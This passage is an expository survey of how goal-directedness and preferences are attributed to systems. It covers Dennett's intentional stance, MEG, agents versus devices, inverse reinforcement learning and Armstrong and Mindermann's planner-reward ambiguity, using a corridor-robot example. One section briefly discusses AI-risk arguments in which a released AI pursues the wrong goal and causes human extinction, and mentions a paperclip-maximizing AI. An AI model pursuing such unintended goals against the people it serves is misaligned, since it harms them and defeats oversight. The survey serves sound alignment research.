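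An obvious reply is that nobody could build the conversation machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. At a conference in 1978, Dennett suggested also requiring the system to respond sensibly without such an explosion in the resources it needs. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how the machine works inside. He also doubts that the condition is enough. A computer that calculated the paths of all the particles in a person's body could imitate that person without searching through conversations, and Block thinks it arguably wouldn't be intelligent either.

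*True Believers* offers a less direct defense. Dennett argues that a finite system needs a compact, flexible way of representing the world to cope with as many situations as a person does. In practice, then, rich behavior is evidence about the machinery that produces it, even if the definition of belief doesn't mention that machinery. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument altogether because the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

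Testing a program in new situations can reveal that it is a lookup table. The table for program B has no entry for a charger on square 6, while B's rule works in a corridor of any length. But programmers who knew the range of the test in advance could make the table large enough to pass. In Block's example, a pure interpretationist must therefore conclude that the table wants the charger. Anyone who finds that absurd needs to add a condition about the mechanism that produces the behavior. Some theories go further and require the system to represent its goals internally.

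### Whether preferences depend on the observer

In 1971, Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. Someone who has read program B's code can predict every move without mentioning a goal, while a passerby may have no better method than supposing that the robot wants the charger. It would be strange if whether B has a preference depended on which of them was predicting its moves.

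In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the blogger jbkjr (2021) accepts a reading of Dennett on which no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is an objective fact. In the comments, Shah agrees that seeing something as an agent depends mainly on our understanding of it, and expects programmers to anthropomorphize laptops much less than other people do.

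By 1981, Dennett wanted to discourage the observer-relative reading. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but not whether it would succeed if they did. The pattern is therefore the same for every observer, since someone reading the code could also discover that "wants the charger" predicts B. But the preference still depends partly on the observer, because Dennett excluded the lectern on the grounds that the stance adds nothing to what we already know, and what people already know varies.

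In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025), who had argued together with Dietrich that preferences are real, avoids the difficulty by treating the stance's success as evidence of agency rather than as the definition of agency. Similarly, a driving license is evidence that someone can drive, but having the license is not the same as being able to drive. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and nobody concludes from this that gravity exists only for those who use the explanation.

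List's version also handles Block's machine more easily, because it treats predictive success as evidence of agency, and evidence can mislead. But it is less simple than Dennett's answer, because we then need a separate account of what agency is. List says that an agent acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, so we still have to determine whether a program has such states.

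### When two interpretations predict equally well

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones interpret the same person, Ella, differently. Suppose each makes 100 yes-or-no predictions about her. They agree on 90 and are right about 86 of these. Each is also right in five of the ten disagreements, for a total of 91 correct predictions. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve, and each can treat the remaining errors as noise.

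Davidson thought that rival interpretations were no more troubling than Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks the analogy is poor, because Brown and Jones don't always expect the same behavior. They might even disagree about whether Ella will take her own life. If Jones predicted that she wouldn't and she did, he could count it as an error, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts whether she will order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that there may be two real patterns and no deeper fact about which one gives Ella's true beliefs and desires.

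He expected this to matter little in practice for people, because there is so much behavior to interpret. He borrowed an analogy from John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions. Program A's moves in a corridor of five squares are like a very short message, so several goals explain them equally well.

Some rival attributions fit any amount of behavior. For example, A might want the charger but believe that it is always on square 5. Dennett's rule about beliefs counts against this attribution, since a working sensor would have given A the charger's actual location and nothing explains the error. The rule narrows the possible attributions where behavior can't, but only because the observer assumes that A is good at forming beliefs.

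### Why the stance cannot carry arguments about AI risk

Even a unique and accurate attribution may be little help in predicting what a system will do in circumstances nobody has observed. Shah raised this problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. People who warn about AI risk typically predict that a system will behave in some new way after release and cause human extinction. When asked why, they often answer that it will be an agent with the wrong goal.

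Shah objects that this answer doesn't explain enough if "agent" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system reliably. The stance may have worked in every situation so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction, so we need a separate reason to expect it to work in one that does. Shah suggests looking at how the system works inside, at trends in the behavior of AI systems, and at the kinds of solutions that training tends to favor.

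jbkjr replied that we can require an attribution to predict behavior in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. But to know in advance whether it will, we need assumptions about the system's architecture and training, and the attribution should follow the actual causes of its behavior as closely as possible. Shah agreed. In the corridor, a thousand more runs with the charger on square 5 would not reveal whether the robot is running A or B, but a look at the code would.

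## Measuring how well a goal explains behavior

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much mentioning a goal improves a description of a program. Some count the bits that the goal saves, and others calculate how much more probable the goal makes the program's actions.

### How many bits a goal saves

Each entry in a table of program B's moves is one of three moves, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits to record. The 25 entries for a corridor of 5 squares take about 40 bits, and the 10,000 entries for a corridor of 100 squares take about 15,850. Stating the goal "go to the charger" instead of listing every move therefore saves thousands of bits in the longer corridor.

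But a description can easily be shorter than a table without mentioning a goal. "Move right, then stop" describes program A as briefly as "wants square 5" does. Program B also has a short rule of this kind, which is to compare the charger's number with the robot's own and step in that direction. A goal has to describe the behavior more briefly than the shortest such rule, and in a corridor it hardly can.

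The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* turns this comparison into a definition. An agent's behavior complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces its actions from its past inputs and outputs. Its utility complexity is the length of the shortest utility function that makes those actions optimal, assuming the agent predicts its surroundings by Solomonoff induction. This is an idealized method that uses every computable explanation of the data and favors short ones. The *telos margin* is the behavior complexity minus the utility complexity, plus a constant to account for converting one form into the other.

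This definition accounts for the result that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A function that rewards an agent for doing whatever it does has to contain the agent's whole program, so it doesn't shorten the description of the behavior. A function that gives everything a utility of 0 is very short, but it makes every action optimal. The definition therefore adds to the function's complexity the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behavior from everything else the function permits. For the zero function, that number is nearly the whole behavior complexity. A pocket calculator has almost no margin, since the goal of giving the right answers is as complex as the calculations. An AI that overcomes every obstacle to making paperclips has an enormous margin, and humans fall somewhere in between.

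A large margin is harder to achieve than the paperclip example suggests. Suppose 50,000 bytes of code can train a chess network with a billion parameters, and 100 bytes are enough to recognize checkmate. Despite the network's size, the shortest program for its moves is not much longer than 50,000 bytes, because a program can train the network and then run it. In general, a planner and a goal together make up a program for the behavior, so the shortest such program can exceed the length of the goal by at most the length of the planner.

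This limit does not apply to the telos margin, because its ideal planner uses Solomonoff induction, which no program can carry out. However, real agents rarely do exactly what an ideal planner would. If a chess program blunders, the utility function has to make its blunders optimal, which may take as many bits as listing them. The lengths also depend on the programming language. The choice matters little for a system with a huge margin, but it could decide the result for programs as short as A and B.

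### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two kinds of description by their probabilities. It defines a *device* as a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* has a utility function and makes the best move according to that function, except that with probability ε it makes some other move.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as something with a goal, because "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, only reacts to the current position, but "wants to win" describes it far more simply than a list of its weights.

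The observer begins by considering agents and devices equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_agent is the probability of the recorded actions if the system is an agent, averaged over the candidate goals and error rates. M_device is the corresponding average over devices.

To apply these formulas to the corridor, suppose an observer sees each program make one move from each of the 25 combinations of robot and charger positions. The candidate goals are the charger and each of the five squares, and pushing against an end wall counts as an error. If a goal predicts all 25 moves, the probability of those moves under that goal, averaged over all error rates, is 1/26. With six equally likely goals, M_agent for A and for B is therefore about 1/6 × 1/26 = 1/156. Suppose a device can sense only the robot's own square, and the observer doesn't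 know in advance how it will react to each one. M_device for A is then (1/21)⁵, or about one in four million.

| Program | Odds |
|---|---|
| A | 26,000 to 1 for an agent |
| B | 7.9 billion to 1 for an agent |
| C | 32 to 1 for a device |

These results look sensible, but they depend on which goals and devices the observer considers. If a device can sense only whether the charger is to the left, to the right or on the same square, the odds that B is an agent fall to 586 to 1, because a few observations are then enough to learn B's rule. If the observer adds "shuttle between squares 2 and 3" to the goals, the odds that C is an agent rise to 22,000 to 1.

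To avoid choosing a list, the observer could consider every computable device and utility function and give each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. But the devices would then include every agent's planner with the goal built in. If the planner takes *c* bits, no record, however long, can favor the agent by much more than 2^*c* to 1. A similar argument shows that simplicity cannot separate a system's goals from its biases.

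Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a *speed prior*, which also gives less weight to devices that take longer to compute. This creates the opposite problem: it doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest reducing the weight of each goal to 2^−2ℓ. The theory doesn't require this exact penalty, and a different one could cause some agents to be classified as devices.

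The experiments used a simpler setting, a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each of the four candidate goals was to reach a different balloon. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, so there were 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of each class's probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

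| Behavior | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path favors the agent explanation over the device explanation by about 940 to 1. The detour favors it by almost 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is so hard to reach that even an inefficient route is strong evidence of an agent. The agent that changed balloons scored 30.30 only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance it scored 92.14, and the device explanation did better.

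For the random walk, the calculation gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device. But assigning each move a probability of ¼ would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than either class. The method only compares agents with devices, so it can favor one even if neither explains anything. An observer should therefore also check how well the favored class predicts the moves.

A trivial goal, such as a constant reward, predicts behavior no better than guessing, because the formula divides the probability equally among the best moves. The formula's treatment of errors is a more serious weakness. An average chess player who loses to a grandmaster is clearly trying to win. The player's mistakes come mostly in difficult positions and often look good to someone who has missed a threat, unlike random moves scattered evenly over the game. A fixed error rate treats such mistakes as noise,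 although Dennett's stance can explain them by the player's false beliefs.

### Goals of physical structures

Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already knows which part of the world is the system and what its inputs and outputs are. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, makes neither assumption. The model's world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life. Any arrangement of a finite set of cells at a given time counts as a structure that might have a goal. Oesterheld developed the model for ethics, to add up how well a world's history satisfies the preferences of everything in it.

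Let str@i mean that structure str exists at time step i. The probability that its utility function is u is then

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

P(u) is the plausibility of u before we look at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for simpler functions. P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have put this structure there. Oesterheld accepts that the cells contain no "true intentions" to discover. To say that u is the structure's goal therefore means that someone chose the structure to maximize u.

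If almost any structure would produce a result, producing it doesn't count as evidence that the result is a structure's goal. For example, entropy usually increases whatever structure is present, so someone who wanted more entropy would have little reason to choose one structure over another. They would therefore be unlikely to choose this one, which lowers the probability that increasing entropy is its goal.

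Suppose someone had to choose among programs A, B and C. We consider three possibilities equally likely: the chooser wanted the robot to reach the charger, wanted it to reach square 5, or didn't care. A chooser who wanted the charger picks B with probability 0.9, and A or C with probability 0.05 each. One who wanted square 5 picks A with probability 0.9, and B or C with probability 0.05 each. One who didn't care picks each program with probability ⅓. If we then find program B, the probability that its goal is the charger is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.33) ≈ 0.70. If we find C, the probability that it has no preference is 0.33 / (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.33) ≈ 0.77.

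As before, adding a goal of shuttling can change the answer. Suppose a chooser who wanted shuttling would pick C with probability 0.9. The probability of this goal given C is 0.68 if we consider it as plausible as each of the others, and 0.17 if we consider it a tenth as plausible. The prior P(u) prevents us from concluding that every structure's goal is its own behavior, but a preference for simplicity gives little reason to consider shuttling less plausible, since it takes few words to describe.

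These calculations assume that exactly one utility function is correct, so the probabilities add up to 1. Oesterheld assumes this too, but notes that some structures seem to have several utility functions and others none. Similarly, a doctor diagnosing a patient from symptoms may find two diseases or none. We could instead ask separately whether the structure has each utility function, and the probabilities could then add up to more or less than 1. If we keep the total at 1, most of the probability for a structure without preferences goes to constant utility functions, which make no difference to any decision.

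Nobody can apply the full formula, because it includes every possible utility function and the suggested prior is incomputable. The formula also requires an account of what a rational chooser would do, which decision theorists still dispute.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which they could compute for small examples. MEG measures how much a goal helps predict a system's decisions, rather than the probability that the system is an agent.

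To apply it, we first need to know what behavior a goal predicts. An agent with utility function U might be skilled or clumsy, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility it could achieve. For each one they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. Call the set of these policies Π_U. The score of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | observations) − log 1/|D| ) ].

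The sum is over the system's decisions D, each with |D| options. E_π averages over what happens when the system follows π. The formula compares the best prediction based on the goal with a uniform guess. For a single decision, π′ gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). A large β means a skilled agent, and β = 0 means random choice.

Suppose the robot starts on square 3, the charger is on square 2 or square 4 with equal probability, and the robot makes one move. Utility is 1 if it reaches the charger and 0 otherwise. Program B always reaches the charger, so its moves can be predicted almost perfectly with a large enough β, and the program's score is 0 − ln ⅓ ≈ 1.10. For a robot that reaches the charger with probability 0.8, the best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to the move that reaches the charger and 0.1 to each of the other two. The average logarithm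 is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.64, and the score is −0.64 + 1.10 = 0.46.

| Robot | Chance of reaching the charger | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Program B | 1 | 1.10 |
| Usually goes to the charger | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| Program A, always moves right | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Moves at random | 0.33 | 0 |
| Always moves away from the charger | 0 | 0.41 |

The last robot scores well because β can be negative. MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is accidental, and a robot that consistently misses the charger isn't doing so by accident. Its score is lower than B's because the goal of avoiding the charger doesn't predict which of the two wrong moves the robot will make. With only two options, a system that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who finds this odd can make the score negative when performance is worse than chance.

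Multiplying a utility function by 2 or adding 7 to it doesn't change MEG, because β adjusts to compensate. MEG is 0 for any utility that the system cannot affect. It is highest for a system that follows the only optimal policy, and this maximum grows with the number of decisions and options.

If we don't know the goal, we can take the highest score over a class 𝒰 of utility functions:

MEG_𝒰(π) = max over U in 𝒰 of MEG_U(π).

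The class might contain every utility function of some chosen variables. If utility can depend only on the square where the robot ends up, program A scores 1.10, because a preference for square 4 predicts its move perfectly. Program B scores 0.41, because no preference among the squares predicts whether it will go left or right. To detect B's goal, we have to let utility also depend on the charger's position.

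The choice of variables also lets MEG avoid the result that any behavior maximizes some utility function. If utility could depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, for this reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces is uninformative. If utility depends only on the present square, program C cannot score more than about 0.41 per move in a long run, because any preference for square 3 over square 2 makes the move back to 2 harder to predict. If utility can also depend on the previous square, C reaches the maximum of 1.10.

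Leaving out a variable can make a goal-directed system look aimless. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness in a chosen set of variables, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

### Means that look like ends

The choice of variables matters less for goals in the distant future. Suppose program B goes to the charger each evening because its designer wants a full battery the next morning, and the robot's moves affect the morning's battery only through whether it reaches the charger. MacDermott and colleagues prove that B must score at least as high for reaching the charger as for having a full battery. They call reaching the charger a *pseudo-terminal goal* because it looks like something the robot wants for its own sake.

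The proof converts any utility function over the later outcome T into one over the intermediate outcome S:

U_S(s) = Σ_t P(T = t | S = s) × U_T(t).

For example, suppose a full battery has a utility of 1 and any other level has a utility of 0. If the battery is full with probability 0.9 when the robot reaches the charger and 0.2 when it doesn't, we assign a utility of 0.9 to reaching the charger and 0.2 to not reaching it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both utility functions. We can therefore use the goal of reaching the charger to make any prediction we could make from the goal of a full battery, so the best prediction from the charger goal is at least as good.

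This helps in the search for long-term goals, because a system directed at something next week will also look directed at something tomorrow. However, the score cannot be used to tell a means from an end. The theorem also requires that the system's actions affect the later outcome only through the intermediate one. If the robot's driving also drains the battery, knowing that it reached the charger is not enough to predict the later outcome, and the theorem no longer applies.

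### Tests on a grid with a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent toward a cliff. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. An optimal policy had a MEG score of 37.8 for this reward. A policy that deviated at random at a rate of 0.1 scored 2.4, and one with a rate of 0.9 scored almost 0.

The first drop is surprisingly steep. A likely reason is that the policies MEG uses for its predictions make mistakes mainly where they do little harm, whereas the tested policy was just as likely to make one next to the cliff as anywhere else. MEG assumes a particular pattern of errors, though not a fixed error rate.

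A small neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted each policy's moves. The resulting score was 26.1 for the policy with an error rate of 0.1 and 34.3 for the optimal policy, slightly less than the optimal policy's score with the true reward. Such a search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

Another experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies succeed. The score from the search stayed between about 32 and 35. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the search could find a narrower goal than the one the designers had set to explain its behavior.

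### Whether the scores are objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be an objective property of a system. Some of its examples involve a mouse in a maze that may be looking for cheese. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so every mouse seems to be pursuing cheese optimally. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse wherever it goes, every mouse seems to be pursuing the black hole.

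MEG handles both cases reasonably well. When all policies achieve the same utility, the goal predicts only random choice, so every mouse scores 0. A mouse might still want the black hole, but its behavior could not provide evidence of that.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or only the protein in it. An observer can tell some of these goals apart by changing the food, but can always think of further distinctions, and no formula determines which ones to include. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG treats everything except the system as a fixed environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

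They conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agency in general. It lists four conditions for agency: a system has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Whether a thermostat meets them depends on a *reference frame*, meaning the observer's prior decisions about how to measure each condition.

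These arguments don't make the scores arbitrary, because observers who choose the same variables, environment and class of utility functions will get the same MEG for a policy. Two observers who make different choices can disagree about whether a program has a goal even if both have calculated correctly. They would then have to compare their predictions in situations neither used for the measurement.

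MEG doesn't make that comparison, since it measures prediction only in the situations a system encounters. If the charger is always on square 5, A and B have the same score for reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit. An alternative would be to predict a system's goals from how developers trained it. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, a theory that could do this would be an important advance.

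### Measuring effort and distraction in language models

A system may also score badly because it lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures such as MEG confuse having a goal with being good at achieving it. They instead compare a system's performance R with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

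GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random).

Suppose a robot reaches its charger 60 percent of the time. Its poor sensor limits it to 80 percent at best, and moving at random would get it there a third of the time. Its score is (0.60 − 0.33) / (0.80 − 0.33) ≈ 0.57. A robot with the same sensor that reached the charger 80 percent of the time would score 1, even though it sometimes failed. A robot that did worse than random would have a negative score.

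Everitt and colleagues tested language models on tasks with up to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring their heights with a noisy instrument. To estimate its ability, the researchers first asked the model only to measure a block's height. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured heights equally well during the tower task.

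Most models fell short of what they could do, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

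Because the instructions specify the goal, nobody can choose a utility function afterwards to fit the behavior. But the method cannot detect a goal that nobody assigned. It also depends on the estimate of ability. A model that was also careless in the simpler task could appear fully goal-directed, because its ability would be underestimated.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, departs from the best route when moving through mazes to a goal square. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

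When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it toward the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent in the same mazes without a key.

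An agent that wanted only the goal square and made random errors would not drift toward keys, so an observer could predict the model better by adding "collect keys" to its goals. But the model might instead have wanted only the goal square and wrongly expected the key to be useful, since keys usually are. That explanation predicts the same wrong moves.

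## Separating goals from mistakes in imperfect reasoners

The language model that collected useless keys in a maze may have wanted keys, or it may have wanted only to reach the goal square and misjudged what the keys were for. When an observer infers a goal from imperfect behavior, a move that doesn't serve that goal can be either a mistake or a sign of a different goal. The problem is easier if the observer assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, but several goals can still fit its behavior.

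### Goals of an agent that makes no mistakes

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) wanted to use it to teach machines by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing. Any reward function that leads to good copies is enough if the aim is only to have a machine copy a skill, but learning the agent's preferences requires finding the right one.

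Ng and Russell found the exact condition for a reward function to fit an optimal policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as follows. A policy π is optimal for the reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for each state. P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π, and P_a gives them for action a. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward for each step it is delayed. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state for an agent that follows π. The condition therefore means that the agent can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

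Program A, which moves right and stops on square 5, satisfies this condition for many reward functions. Suppose γ is 0.9. A reward of 1 on square 5 and 0 elsewhere fits, but so does a reward function that also gives 0.8 on square 3. Staying on square 3 forever would then earn a discounted total of 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. Going on to square 5 earns nothing on the next step and 1 point on every step after that, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. A reward of 0 everywhere also fits, as it does for every policy.

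According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That rule gives a single answer, but the agent's own reward function may not be the one with the widest margin.

Amin and Singh point out that some of the ambiguity is harmless because it concerns only the unit and the zero point. The harmful ambiguity arises because the observer has watched the agent in only one environment. If someone inserts two worthless squares between squares 4 and 5, going on from square 3 brings only 0.9³ × 10 ≈ 7.3 points. A robot that values square 3 at 0.8 will now stop there, while one that values only square 5 will drive past.

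An experimenter who can freely rearrange the environment can measure every reward to any precision. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs, then measures the other states against gambles between those two, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern method. Because the experimenter can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh also ran simulations on grids of 100 squares where they could only add or remove walls. The best square was worth 10 points, and methods based on observing the agent in one maze were off by more than 5 points on some square, even with the best settings.

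No experiment can rule out a constant reward, so Amin and Singh set this case aside. They also assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, and their experiments are informative only under that assumption.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of optimality. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. A pair is *compatible* with the observed policy π if

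p(R) = π.

The observer knows π and has to find both p and R. Program A has very different compatible pairs:

| Planner | Reward | What A wants |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the moves that bring the most reward | 1 on square 5, 0 elsewhere | To be on square 5 |
| Makes the moves that bring the least reward | −1 on square 5, 0 elsewhere | To avoid square 5 |
| Misreads the map and aims two squares to the right of the best one | 1 on square 3, 0 elsewhere | To be on square 3 |
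| Makes A's moves whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Makes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each of A's moves, 0 for any other | To make A's moves |
| Makes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each of A's moves, 0 for any other | Not to make A's moves |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the last three rows *degenerate*. Anyone can construct them for any policy without learning anything about the agent. The three pairs are (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), where p_π is the indifferent planner, p_g is the greedy planner, and R_π, like Shah's U, rewards the agent for following π. A minus sign in front of a planner reverses the sign of every reward it is given, so −p(R) = p(−R).

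Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-step proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function. Conversely, any planner that can produce the policy does so for some reward function.

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent will do in every situation. In the corridor, the good planner that wants square 5 and the perverse planner that wants to avoid it both drive to square 5, no matter how many squares are added. Amin and Singh could tell rewards apart in their experiments because they held the planner fixed.

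Nor can the observer escape by using probabilities. To calculate how likely a policy is given a reward function, we have to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p).

The formula requires P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation, and behavior alone doesn't supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

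### What an assistant stands to lose

The ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to act on the inferred goal. Suppose an assistant knows a person's complete policy, knows nothing about the person's planner, and wants to maximize the person's reward. The *regret* of the assistant's policy is how far it falls short of the best one:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

V(π, R) is the expected total reward of policy π, and V*(R) is the highest total that any policy could achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from work by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues on corrupted reward signals:

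max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function under which its regret, the gap between what it earns and the most it could earn, is at least half the maximum possible. To see why, take a reward function R and its opposite, −R. Suppose policies can earn anywhere from −10 to 10 points under R, and the assistant's policy earns 4. Its regret is then 6. Under −R, the same policy earns −4 and the best policy earns 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for any policy, so at least one is 10 or more. By Theorem 1, both R and −R are compatible with everything the person does.

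An assistant may also change how a person behaves, as a manipulative advertisement does when it gets someone to buy a product. The person may be planning well and now want the product, or their goals may be unchanged and the advertisement may have disrupted their planning. Both explanations predict the same purchases, but only in the second has the advertiser led the person away from their own goals.

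### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Most people would reject the map-reading error in the table for that reason. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether we could find the right pair with Occam's razor. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

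Their Proposition 7 is that the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs. To see why, suppose the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. If another 100 bits of code are enough to wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input and pair that planner with a reward of 0, the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. A similar wrapper turns the policy into a reward for following it.

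By Proposition 8, if (p, R) is compatible, then (−p, −R) is also compatible and has about the same complexity, since it only adds two minus signs. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes an agent that wants square 5 from one that wants to avoid it but acts against its own wants.

The two propositions are weaker than they may seem, because pairs can be close in length without being close in probability. If a pair of length ℓ bits gets the usual weight of 2^−ℓ, 100 extra bits make it about 10³⁰ times less likely. If the pair we consider reasonable were the shortest of all, the razor would still rank it above the indifferent pair. To show that the razor fails, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair to be substantially longer than the degenerate ones.

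They argue for this claim, their Conjecture 9, but do not prove it. A proof would require a definition of "reasonable", which they note would probably solve the whole problem. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality. They expect such a pair to be long because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that these judgments vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so a particular pair contains choices that the policy doesn't determine. People have also looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

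Armstrong and Mindermann also considered whether it would help to measure simplicity by computing time as well as length. This would penalize the greedy pair, because a robot with three possible moves has to run the policy three times to find out which move earns the reward. But the indifferent pair runs the policy only once, so it avoids that penalty. Another suggestion was to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but a planner could still meet the requirement by acting as the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest, in whatever proportion balances the complexity.

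### Whether Occam's razor is enough after all

In 2019 a critic objected that Conjecture 9 is the crucial step and that none of the arguments establishes it. If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, any short program for the policy has to contain the intended planner and reward function. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they have to contain that planner and reward function too. They would then be slightly longer than the intended pair, and the razor would rule them out.

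A robot that can find its charger in any building shows how this could happen. The shortest program for its moves might well be a route planner and the target "charger". An indifferent planner that produced the same moves in every building would have to contain the same route planner and target, plus code to ignore the official reward. For program A, however, a planner and a goal are no shorter than "move right until square 5". Whether the critic's hypothesis is true therefore depends on the system.

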